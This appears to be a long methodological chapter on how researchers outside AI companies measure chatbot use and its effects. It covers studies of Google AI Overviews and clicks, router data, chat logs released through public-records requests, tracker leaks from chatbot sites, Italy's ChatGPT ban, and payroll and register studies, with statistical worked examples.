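In 2024 Google began to show AI Overviews, summaries written by AI, at the top of many results pages. Publishers that depend on visits from Google blamed the summaries for falling traffic. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tested this claim with the March 2025 records of the 900 panellists, who made 68,879 different Google searches.

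The log recorded what people had searched for but not what Google had shown them. Pew therefore had a scraping service run every search again in April, and saved the links and any AI summary. It counted a click if the next address the person had visited matched one of the saved links.

Google showed a summary for 12,593 of the searches, or 18%.

| What people did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
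|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | Not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Most of the remaining visits led to another Google page or to a site not among the saved links. Pew's "ended the session" category is broad because it includes anyone who left the browser for five seconds or more.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the summary from the effect of the kind of search. Google showed summaries for 60% of searches that began with a question word and 53% of those with ten or more words, but only 8% of one- or two-word searches. Many very short searches are just the name of a website, and people who type one will click through to the site regardless of what else is on the page.

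*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses Pew's data to allow for this. Its model accounts for a search's length, whether it began with a question word, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and how readily each person clicked in general. For searches that were not questions and did not combine a noun with a verb, the odds of a click were still about half as high when a summary appeared (e^−0.68 ≈ 0.51). The gap narrowed as searches got longer. The paper makes no causal claim, and three features of a search's wording capture little of what the person wanted to know.

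### Google's objection

A Google spokesperson told Search Engine Journal that the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset that is not representative of Search traffic" (*Validity Of Pew Research On Google AI Search Results Challenged*). Pew said it was confident in its research and that web analytics firms had reached broadly similar results, according to a BBC report quoted in Pixel Envy's *That Pew Report Is Sure Looking Like a Foundational Text, Unfortunately*.

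In Search Engine Journal, Duane Forrester, formerly of Microsoft's Bing, objected that some 66,000 searches were far too few when Google handles almost 500 billion a month. He is mistaken because the margin of error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the fraction of all searches it covers. The number of people matters more, since some click far more than others. The 91,121 visits to Google pages came from 647 panellists, about 141 each. If the correlation between one person's visits is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 140 × 0.1 = 15, and the visits count as about 6,000 independent ones. That is still ample to distinguish 8% from 15%, but not to compare small age groups.

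The delay between the searches in March and the repeats in April is a better objection, since Google's summaries change from week to week. But if the resulting errors are unrelated to how people click, they make the gap look smaller than it is. Say a fifth of the pages that Pew labelled as having a summary had none in March, and people clicked on 15% of those. The click rate on pages that did have one would then be (8 − 0.2 × 15) / 0.8, or 6.25%, not 8%. Pew also could not match clicks on results that had dropped off the first page by April, so both of its click rates may be too low. Using the browser's record of where each visit came from, Shi and colleagues found that 31.1% of Google queries led to an outside site.

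Google later said that total clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" over the year and that "quality clicks", after which people don't quickly return to Google, had risen slightly (Reid, 2025, *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*). The post gives no figures for either.

Pew measured clicks per results page and Google described total clicks, so both can be right. If 15% of visits to results pages would lead to a click without summaries, and summaries cut that to 8% on 18% of pages, the average falls to 0.82 × 15 + 0.18 × 8 = 13.7%. Google would then need only 9% more searches to keep total clicks unchanged. The dispute depends on whether summaries cause people to search more, which can't be determined from a single month's browsing log.

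### Experiments and publishers' own records

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the effect of Google's AI summaries on clicks without Google's cooperation. They paid 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI summaries before the page appeared and moved the other results up to fill the space. When Google had produced a summary, people who saw it clicked ordinary results 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose extension hid it, so summaries cut these clicks by 38%. On searches without a summary, the two groups clicked equally often, as expected if the extension changed nothing else.

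The number of searches did not differ between the groups, which counts against Google's argument that summaries make up for lost clicks by prompting more searches, though two weeks may be too short for habits to change. Agarwal and Sen later reported in ProMarket, an online publication on competition policy, that people who clicked after seeing a summary stayed on the websites no longer than the others, which conflicts with Google's claim about click quality. The later article reports a 39.8% fall in clicks.

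The participants were active desktop users of Chrome who had signed up for paid research, so the size of the effect may differ on phones. The extension also recorded text that an ordinary browsing log misses. It captured everything a third group typed into AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, but many in that group dropped out or found ways around the extension.

Publishers also have usage records, because their servers log where visitors come from. Wikipedia publishes these counts monthly for each article. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares about half a million English articles with their German and French versions. Google made AI summaries standard in the US in May 2024 but not in the European Union until 2025. By the end of 2024, visits from search engines to the English articles had fallen by 5.45% relative to the German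 ones and by 4.82% relative to the French.

These effects are much smaller than 38% because they average over all searches, most of which had no summary, and over readers in every country. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US. If American readers accounted for the whole fall, their traffic would have fallen by nearly 14%. An event that affected only English-language searches could also have contributed to the fall, a possibility that the experiment's design rules out for the 38% figure.

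For publishers, ChatGPT may matter more in the long run. Shi and colleagues found that only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions were accompanied by a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% for Google. The comparison is uneven because a ChatGPT session can include many questions, and some requests, such as rewriting an email, don't require a website.

### Services that pass prompts to many models

A router lets developers send prompts to many companies' models from one account, so its operator can compare rival models in a way that none of their makers can. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from the router OpenRouter. The team worked for OpenRouter and one of its investors, the venture capital firm a16z.

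The OpenRouter usage records included the time, model and length of each request, but not the text. To identify topics, OpenRouter ran about 0.25% of prompts through a Google classifier, which read at most the first 1,000 characters. The users who wrote those prompts had agreed to this in return for lower prices. Programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by November. Among models whose weights anyone can download, role play made up about 52% of tokens.

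Role play is far rarer in OpenAI's figures (0.4% of conversations) and in donated histories (6.4%), but those sources cover different people. OpenRouter's customers choose their models and pay by the token, and some want models with fewer content restrictions than the big chatbots. Most people who use ordinary chat apps never send anything through a router, and neither do developers who run models on their own computers.

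Counting tokens also gives long requests more weight. Aubakirova and colleagues report that programming prompts average three to four times the length of general ones. If they are four times as long, programming accounts for half of all tokens when it makes up a fifth of requests (4 × 0.2 = 0.8, equal to the other 0.8 of requests at normal length). Free offers also distort the data. The mix of requests to xAI's models broadened suddenly in late November 2025, when some consumer apps began to offer one of them for free.

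Router data are therefore useful for spotting when developers switch models, but they are a poor guide to how the public uses AI. Outsiders also depend on the router company's willingness to share data, much as they depend on a model company's.

### Employers, universities and schools

Organisations that buy chatbot accounts for their staff usually get a dashboard of usage, and some can read the conversations. The UK's Department for Business and Trade gave 1,000 staff Microsoft's Copilot assistant in the last three months of 2024 and later published an evaluation. The dashboard showed an average of 72 uses per person over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. This figure is more reliable than estimates from staff memory would have been, but it depends on Microsoft's definition of a use.

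An employer can also link usage to a person's job, team and output, which the deploying company can't do. But staff know that a manager may be able to read what they type, so they are likely to ask about their health or a new job from a private account, which the employer's logs don't cover. A school's log records pupils using the approved chatbot to practise French, but it misses the use that matters most, such as a pupil having a different chatbot write an essay at home on a phone.

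### Public-record requests

Some of these customers are public bodies, and freedom-of-information laws can force them to release records. Anyone can file a request, and in 2025 journalists began to ask for chatbot conversations.

New Scientist, a British magazine, obtained ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, and published details in March 2025. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts to appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant. His department refused the magazine's first request, for his whole chat history, because the history mixed personal and official chats, but granted a second request for only the official ones.

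That August, the public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX reported on thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from two cities in Washington State, Everett and Bellingham. Officials there had used the chatbot for emails to residents, speeches and policy documents, among other things. Residents could not have known this from the documents alone.

Unlike people who donate their chats, the officials did not decide what to release. But public-records laws cover only records of public business that a public body still holds, not a private company's logs or the public's own conversations. Exemptions for privacy, security or legal advice may also remove the most interesting parts. Officials who learn that their chats can be requested may switch to chats that leave no record.

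Records from two cities and a minister can't show how governments in general use AI. A researcher could send the same request to a random sample of councils and report how many refused, since those that refuse may use chatbots differently from those that comply. The researcher could also ask for monthly counts from the usage dashboard, which a council can release without having staff read and redact every conversation.

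### Twenty million conversations in a copyright case

The largest known release of ChatGPT conversations to outsiders came from a lawsuit. The New York Times and other publishers, who are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in a federal court in New York, wanted to see how ChatGPT uses their articles in its replies. In November 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to produce a random sample of 20 million consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

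OpenAI had argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant to the case, and offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant ones. The court wanted the rest as well, because conversations that do not reproduce any articles may bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. Calculating how often ChatGPT reproduces an article also requires counting the conversations in which it doesn't.

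Outside researchers lack a random sample of this size. Something that happens in one conversation in 100,000 should appear in it about 200 times, typically enough to estimate its frequency to within about 14% either way. But a protective order allows only the publishers' lawyers and experts to see the conversations, and they may use them only for the case. An expert who noticed a pattern of dangerous medical advice could not write a paper about it. The public may learn some totals from expert reports or testimony, unless the court seals them, but those totals will concern copyright and cover no conversations after 2024.

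It is hard to object to that restriction, because the users never agreed to let strangers read their chats.

### What chatbots send to advertisers and trackers

Outsiders can check whether a chatbot website sends data about its visitors to advertisers through the visitors' browsers without needing anyone else's records. The browser has to transmit the data, so a researcher can use the site as a visitor and record the whole transfer.

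For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) opened accounts with 20 popular chatbots, typed "pregnancy test near me" into each and saved all the network traffic. They searched it for the prompt, the name and email address on the account, and the conversation's web address, including encoded and scrambled versions of each. Seventeen of the 20 chatbots shared information with at least one third party, and 15 sent the conversation's web address or identifier. Three (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable text from both the prompt and the reply to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay what visitors did. The private modes that some chatbots offer reduced the sharing substantially.

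Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, tested 42 platforms in May 2026, including some for health, legal and educational advice. They sent several prompts and moved between conversations, because some transfers happen only after the chatbot has titled a conversation. Twenty-one platforms leaked titles to trackers, and nine leaked the exact prompt. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked either, 11 also exposed the user's email address, which would let a tracker connect a question to a person.

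Much of this may be accidental. Trackers routinely collect page titles, such as the headlines on a news site. The same code collects a chatbot's page title, which often summarises what the user has just asked.

Neither team needed to know who uses these products or what they usually ask, because a single recorded transfer proves that a site sends the data. Finding no transfer proves much less. The three chatbots that contacted no third party in the first study included Google's Gemini and Meta AI, whose owners run their own advertising businesses. A company can also pass data on from its servers, where a visitor's browser will not record it. Outsiders also cannot see what the recipients do with the data.

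### Asking the company for a figure

Researchers and journalists can also ask the companies for data. Companies have no general duty to answer, and their answers are often hard to use. In spring 2025, MIT Technology Review found that none of the major AI companies would say how much energy a prompt uses. That August, Google reported that the median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. It did not publish the mean or the number of prompts, so readers could not calculate the total energy used.

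Definitions cause similar trouble. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's November 2026 statement that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's. OpenAI counted only requests that set off a web search, and the news report of the statement does not give a source for the Google figure.

A good request leaves less room for this because it specifies the product, country and period, defines one use, and covers the total as well as the share. It also covers how the company identified the cases and how often its classifier makes mistakes. The only usage data it requests are counts, so the company can't refuse on the ground that answering would expose private conversations.

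For example, a researcher studying AI Overviews could ask Google how many US results pages it showed in a given month with and without a summary, and how many of each led to at least one click on an outside link that was not an advert. The same counts for any randomly chosen users from whom Google withheld the summaries would be the most useful addition, because they would directly measure the summaries' effect on clicks. Google can decline a voluntary request, which is one reason AlgorithmWatch has turned to the Digital Services Act for data on AI Overviews.

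## Measuring effects on people, work and markets

Danish workers who use chatbots with their employer's encouragement earn about 9% more than similar workers in the same occupations who neither use chatbots nor are encouraged to. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) checked both groups' earlier earnings and found that the gap already existed before ChatGPT was released. Someone with perfect records of chatbot use and wages in 2024, but no earlier data, could easily have attributed the whole 9% to chatbots.

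The effect of a product on a person is the difference between what happened to them and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so even complete telemetry does not contain it. Researchers need a substitute, such as the outcomes of people who could not use the product because of random assignment or a government order. They can often find one without the deploying company's help.

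### Experiments in the user's browser

The academics who studied the 2020 US election needed Meta to change people's Facebook feeds for them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed people's X feeds without X's cooperation (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). They recruited 1,256 participants during the 2024 presidential campaign, had them install a browser extension, and ran a preregistered ten-day experiment.

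The 2024 version of the paper describes how the extension worked. When a participant opened the For You feed in Chrome or Edge, X sent a batch of 35 posts, five of them adverts. The extension intercepted the batch before it appeared on screen and sent the text to the researchers' server. There, one model picked out the political posts, and a language model identified those that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. The server then moved these posts up or down the feed, depending on the participant's group.

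Participants rated the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). According to Northeastern Global News, those who saw less hostility became about 2 points warmer on average, and those who saw more became about 2 points cooler. The researchers say American opinion usually shifts by about that much in three years, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. This comparison makes a small change sound large because national averages move slowly. Ten days of data also can't show whether the change would last, grow or fade.

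Detecting such a small effect takes some care. For an 80% chance of finding a true difference δ between two groups, when ratings have a standard deviation of σ, a common rule of thumb is

people per group ≈ 16 × (σ / δ)².

If σ is 20 points and δ is 2, each group needs 1,600 people. The researchers can reduce this number by also asking everyone for a rating before the experiment. If the earlier and later ratings have a correlation of 0.9, the required number is multiplied by 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, which brings it to about 300 per group.

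The extension did not change feeds on phones, where many people read X. People who install research software may also react differently from those who refuse. Each participant's friends kept their ordinary feeds, so the experiment could not measure whether people would write different posts if X made the same change for everyone.

Agarwal and Sen used the same technique to hide Google's AI summaries. An extension could also hide the suggestions that prolong a chatbot conversation, but it can't alter the model. To learn how the chatbot itself affects people, researchers have to assign some of them to use it and others to go without it.

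In 2025, the non-profit evaluator METR ran a randomised experiment on how AI affects programming speed. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Because every developer worked both with and without AI, differences in skill between developers did not distort the result. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Today's tools are far better than those of early 2025, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but the developers' misjudgement is still a reason for caution about surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

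Such trials are becoming harder to run. When METR tried to repeat its trial with newer tools, some developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If those are the tasks where AI helps most, the trial understates the benefit. Smaller studies use weaker designs. AI Productivity's *Researchers Studied What Happens When You Take ChatGPT Away* describes one in which ten office workers kept diaries for four days without language models. They hit obstacles in tasks that had been going smoothly, but diaries can't measure the size of the loss.

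### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT, and OpenAI cut off users in the country until April 28. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues explain in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that economists took an interest because the authority acted to protect privacy and gave no warning, so the timing had nothing to do with how Italian firms or workers were doing.

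Comparing Italy before and after the order would still not be enough, since Easter fell in the second week and output might have dropped anyway. Difference-in-differences handles this by subtracting the change in a place that kept access:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (control after − control before).

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, applied it to more than 8,000 users of GitHub, the code-sharing site, in Italy, Austria and France. Their preferred measure was whether a developer published a release (a finished version of some software) on a given day. The table shows their estimates for the first two working days, with both groups set at the sample average of 2.4% for simplicity.

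| Developers publishing a release on a given day | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2.4% | 1.4% | −1.0 points |
| Austria and France | 2.4% | 2.6% | +0.2 points |

The effect is −1.0 − 0.2 = −1.2 percentage points, half of the original 2.4%. The paper's headline claim that the ban cut Italian developers' output by around 50% comes from this ratio.

The claim is much too strong. The drop appears only in releases by developers who list an employer or other organisation on their profile. Three broader measures of activity show no significant change in that group, and none of the four measures shows a significant change among the other developers. With eight results, one of this size could well be due to chance. The difference in releases had also disappeared by the following Wednesday.

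Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal over a longer period, 16 weeks. They counted new projects, changes to code and proposals for changes, and found that Italian output fell by 6.4% during the ban. Among the quarter of developers who had joined GitHub most recently, it fell by 15.2%.

Yet a later paper by Kreitmeir and Raschky, *The heterogeneous productivity effects of generative AI*, studied 36,000 GitHub users around the same ban and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. Bonabi and colleagues summarise it as finding that less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the four days on either side of the ban, so both results could be true if beginners did well at first and then got stuck. But in the 16-week study, overall output fell most in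 the first week. The ban is therefore decent evidence that some developers already relied on ChatGPT, but it doesn't reliably show which ones gained from it.

The ban also shows the effect of suddenly losing ChatGPT, which is narrower than the tool's value. Developers who had planned their week around it lost it overnight, and some spent working hours trying to get it back, problems that people who had never had it would not have faced.

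### When the comparison fails

Difference-in-differences assumes that, without the ban, Italian output would have risen and fallen in step with output in the other countries. Researchers can't check this for the weeks of the ban, so they check the weeks before it. Bonabi and colleagues found no earlier week that differed significantly from the last one before the ban, and took this as support for the assumption.

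The weekly figures are less reassuring than that test, because Italian output was already falling relative to the other two countries before the ban. Relative output was 6% to 7% higher seven and eight weeks before the ban than in the last week before it. Averaging the weekly estimates gives a fall of 6.4% when measured against all eight weeks before the ban, but only about 4% when measured against the last four.

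A second assumption is that the ban stopped people in Italy from using ChatGPT. They could get round it with a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that on the first working day, Italian searches for VPNs jumped by 52 points on Google's 100-point index, relative to what they would have expected from other EU countries. Use of a hard-to-block route into Tor, an anonymity network, rose by roughly a tenth that week. Bonabi and colleagues tried to deal with this by looking only at the first week, reasoning that few people would have had a VPN by then, but the search data suggest that people were already looking for one.

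VPN use makes the measured effect too small, because

average effect = share of developers who lost access × effect on those developers.

If 30% of Italian developers used ChatGPT and a third of them got around the ban, only 20% of developers lost access. An average fall of 6.4% across all developers would then mean that output fell by 32% among those who lost access, which is a large effect for a product four months old. Either many more developers depended on ChatGPT than this example assumes, or the 6.4% estimate is too high.

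Rival products pose a similar problem. Bonabi and colleagues argue that developers had no other general chatbot available, because Google's Bard, Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude all reached these countries later. They leave out Microsoft's Bing Chat, which had launched in February 2023 and was not covered by the Italian order. They did test whether developers switched to GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant. Output fell by 5.2% in programming languages that Copilot supported and by 8.5% in those it did not. They regard the two figures as similar, and the difference is within the margin of error, but a smaller fall in the supported languages is also what one would expect if some developers had switched.

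Researchers would learn less from a ban on one chatbot today, since about three quarters of the ChatGPT users in one donation study also used other AI services. They would be measuring the effect of losing that chatbot when the next best one is still available.

Comparing the wrong periods can also mislead. Bonabi and colleagues report that access to ChatGPT raised knowledge sharing (code reviews, problem reports and discussions) by 9.6%. But that figure compares the weeks after Italy's ban with the weeks before it, and Italians had access to ChatGPT in both periods. Knowledge sharing did not change significantly during the ban. The rise is therefore not simply an effect of access, and may be a rebound or have an unrelated cause.

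Economists have also used Italy's ChatGPT ban to study markets. Bertomeu and colleagues compared the share prices of Italian firms in different industries and, according to WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023), found harm to both firms' productivity and investor behaviour. Share prices respond within hours, long before output statistics appear. But they reflect how much investors believed ChatGPT was worth to a firm, and in April 2023 investors had little evidence to judge this by.

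Outages are shorter interruptions, and they are now frequent. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that the analytics firm Ookla counted six days of major disruption across four AI apps in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the same quarter of 2026, 39 of them at Claude. A disruption counted as major if complaints from US users exceeded ten times the usual number. An outage often hits every country at once, which leaves no unaffected country for comparison. Researchers could instead compare heavy users with light ones, or places where it was mid-afternoon with places where it was night. They would have to account for outage hours being atypical, since services tend to fail when demand is high. Some of the work on outages so far is descriptive. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, for example, examines what people wrote on Reddit when ChatGPT failed in December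 2024.

A school ban on chatbots would give researchers a longer break in access to study, and they could measure its effects with exam results, which are already recorded. But pupils can still use chatbots at home, so the comparison would measure the effect of the ban rather than the effect of going without AI.

### American payrolls

Most countries and jobs have never had a ban. Researchers look for effects there by using records kept for other purposes, such as payrolls, and working out which people AI is likely to have affected.

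*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month. The records do not show who uses AI, so the researchers match each job title to a standard occupation and score the occupation using GPT-4's ratings of how far a language model could speed up or take over its tasks. They then sort the occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed.

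The study found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the group most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). On the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people for the exposed jobs, not because more of them left or lost their jobs.

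Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and discuss several rival explanations. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet point to the 2022 rise in interest rates. But the gap is almost unchanged after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and it kept growing after rates peaked. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online professional profiles and job adverts, attribute much of the pattern to remote work. In the ADP data, the gap remains after adjusting for remote work, and the two teams have not settled why their results differ.

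Education is a more serious difficulty because exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs. Among firms with records back to 2018, young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the difference to 9 points, which is only weakly significant. The smaller figure is better if the pandemic damaged students' education or if demand for graduates fell for a reason other than AI. But if AI replaces what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, and the payroll records don't show which of these happened.

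The timing also complicates attributing the decline to AI, because Morgan Frank and co-authors found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. In the ADP data, exposed jobs for young workers boomed during the pandemic, then fell roughly back to their 2018 and 2019 levels by November 2022. If the decline were only the end of the boom, it should have stopped there, but it has continued for more than three years. This counts against the pandemic boom as the whole explanation, though it doesn't show that AI is the cause.

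ADP's clients may also be unusual. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the margin of error on the survey figure includes zero. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs for young workers growing faster than the rest. Changes in the survey's weights account for some of this. The evidence does not support applying the 19% to the whole American economy.

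### Danish registers

Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark, the national statistical office, to survey workers about whether they used AI. In late 2024, they invited 115,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, such as accounting, teaching and software development. About 25,000 replied, from 7,000 workplaces. The office then linked their answers to official records of their pay, hours and occupation.

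For each month *t*, the researchers compared users with non-users, relative to November 2022:

outcome = worker's usual level + effects of occupation, age, sex and experience in month *t* + β*ₜ* × (1 if the worker uses chatbots, otherwise 0) + error.

This repeats the Italian calculation every month, with β*ₜ* as the difference-in-differences. β*ₜ* stayed close to zero for earnings and hours, and the results rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. An earlier version, quoted by FlowingData (2025), ruled out effects above 1%. Daily users and people who said they saved more than an hour a day also earned no more than expected. Humlum and Vestergaard mention METR's trial as one reason to doubt reports of time savings, but they also found that many users had taken on new tasks, which may have taken up the time saved.

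By December 2024, however, chatbot users had shifted more of their working hours into new occupations than non-users had, by about 4% of a full-time job. Chatbots may help people change occupation, or people who have just changed may use chatbots because they need more help.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree about jobs

Neither the American study nor the Danish one found a general loss of work, and young people's employment fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark as well as in the United States. News reports still often present the American study as evidence that AI destroys jobs and the Danish one as evidence that it doesn't.

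They disagree about who is responsible for the fall. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces that encourage chatbots with workplaces that don't, and found that the share of young workers changed in the same way in both. They calculate that, at the limit of their margin of error, adoption could explain at most 0.14 percentage points of a 0.6-point fall in that share.

Suppose every employer of software developers hires 10% fewer juniors because it has read that AI will soon write all code, whether or not its own staff use a chatbot. A comparison of occupations would show a 10% fall, but a comparison of workplaces that use chatbots with those that don't would show no difference. Both comparisons would give the same results if the cause had nothing to do with AI. The Danish result is therefore good evidence against the explanation that firms adopt chatbots and then need fewer juniors, but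 it leaves open whether expectations about AI have reduced hiring.

The test is weaker than it looks even for that story, because some workers use chatbots without their employer's encouragement. About 7% of workers used one daily where the employer had taken no initiative, compared with 18% where the employer encouraged use but did nothing else. With a difference of 11 percentage points, if each daily user reduced the need for labour by 10%, total hours would be only about 1.1% lower in the workplaces that encouraged use. The Danish estimates for total hours only rule out changes above 2%, so they are too imprecise to detect an effect of that size.

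The Danish records also end earlier, in December 2024, before coding agents came into wide use. The American records run for another 18 months, during which the gap widened. Humlum and Vestergaard also rely on a survey in which 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. But the survey went only to people who had a job in one of the 11 occupations, so it missed the people most likely to have lost out, those whom nobody hired.

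### What the company's records would add

The American study already uses some telemetry from the Anthropic Economic Index, which shows which occupations' tasks people bring to Claude and whether they hand the task over or work through it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, but not in the same way where they mostly work with Claude. The decline for exposed young workers was also steepest in the states that use Claude most. These measures are still averages for an occupation or a state, so a 24-year-old developer who uses Claude all day gets the same score as one whose employer forbids it.

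Scores of this kind dilute the measured effect. Suppose heavy use of AI lets a firm manage with 20% fewer juniors, and 60% of firms hiring in exposed occupations use it heavily, compared with 20% of firms elsewhere. The gap between occupations would then be (0.6 − 0.2) × 20%, or 8 percentage points. A researcher who knew each firm's actual use could look for the full 20% effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not do this even with public information about which firms have adopted AI, because ADP removes the firms' identities.

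To study pay and hours, researchers would want records of each person's own use. Respondents to the Danish survey reported how often they used a chatbot, but the company's logs would show their actual frequency of use, the tasks involved and the date they started. To study hiring, researchers would need totals for each firm, because someone whom no firm hired has no work account.

Better records of use would not remove the problem of the Danish workers who already earned 9% more, because people choose how much they use a chatbot and heavy users differ from the rest. But companies often release a new feature to a random subset of users first, and only the deploying company has the list of who got it early. Linking that list to pay records inside a statistical office, with the users' consent, would combine a randomised experiment with official data on earnings. Statistics Denmark has already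 done this kind of linking for a survey.

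## From an outside sample to a figure for all users

Nobody outside a deploying company can draw a random sample of its users. Outsiders try to estimate a figure for all users from the people who donated their chats, joined a panel or posted in public. Statisticians have worked out how large the resulting errors can be and how to correct some of them, but the corrections often need a number that only the company has.

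### A small difference in who donates

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's million users ask it for emotional support every week, and these users are somewhat keener than others to donate their chats. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for how far the average in a sample is from the average in the population:

error = *r* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × σ

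Here *f* is the share of all users who are in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the trait across all users, and *r* is the correlation across all users between having the trait and being in the sample. Meng calls *r* the data defect correlation.

In the proof, every user gets a 1 if they are in the sample and a 0 if they are not. The sample average minus the population average equals the covariance between this indicator and the trait, divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the indicator's standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing that by *f* gives the middle term. The formula therefore holds however people entered the sample, as long as the recorded values are true.

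With 1,000 donors, *f* is 0.001. For a trait that 10% of users have, σ is √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3. If *r* is 0.005,

error = 0.005 × √(0.999 / 0.001) × 0.3 ≈ 0.047.

The study would report 14.7% instead of 10%. The usual 95% margin for 1,000 people is 1.9 points, so the true figure lies far outside it. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) gives the size of an equally accurate random sample as roughly *f* / (1 − *f*) divided by *r*², which here is 0.001001 / 0.000025, or 40 people.

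In this example, a correlation as small as 0.005 means that 147 of the 100,000 users with the trait donated, along with 853 of the other 900,000, so users with the trait were about 1.55 times as likely to donate. Differences of that size are ordinary. In Zhang and colleagues' study of Character.AI users, for example, single people had about 1.5 times the odds of donating that people in relationships had, other things being equal (e^0.40).

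Recruiting more donors doesn't correct the estimate if the same kinds of people keep saying yes. With 10,000 donors and the same difference in willingness, the study's estimate would still be 14.7%, but with a margin of error of 0.6 points. As Meng points out, more data then makes us surer of a wrong figure.

Meng illustrates the formula with the 2016 US presidential election, using a large survey to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and reporting it to the survey. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, would estimate Trump's vote share no more accurately than a random sample of about 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies the same formula to a poll on the 2024 election and finds that the errors still reduced the effective sample size by more than 99% in the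 biggest states.

A correlation of 0.005 doesn't apply to a much larger population, though. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when OpenAI published its 2025 study. For 1,000 donors from that population, a correlation of 0.005 would imply an error of 125 percentage points, which is impossible. If users with the trait are again 1.55 times as likely to donate, the correlation is only about 0.0002 and the error is again 4.7 points. For chatbots, it is easier to think about how much more willing one group is to donate than another than to think about the correlation.

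Researchers can't calculate the correlation from the sample alone because they never observe the people who are missing, as *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) points out. They can calculate it afterwards if somebody publishes the true total. *Big data, big problems* (2021) describes how researchers did this for surveys of Covid-19 vaccination, using official counts of people vaccinated. Election results also provide such a total. There is no official count of chatbot use, only whatever figures the company chooses to release.

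### Weighting, and the totals it needs

Weighting corrects for measurable differences between the sample and the population. Suppose 60% of donors are under 30, but only 40% of the chatbot's users are. Among the donors, 20% of the younger group and 5% of the older group use the chatbot for emotional support. The unweighted estimate is 14%, and weighting each age group by its share of users lowers it to 11%.

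unweighted estimate = 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%

weighted estimate = 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%

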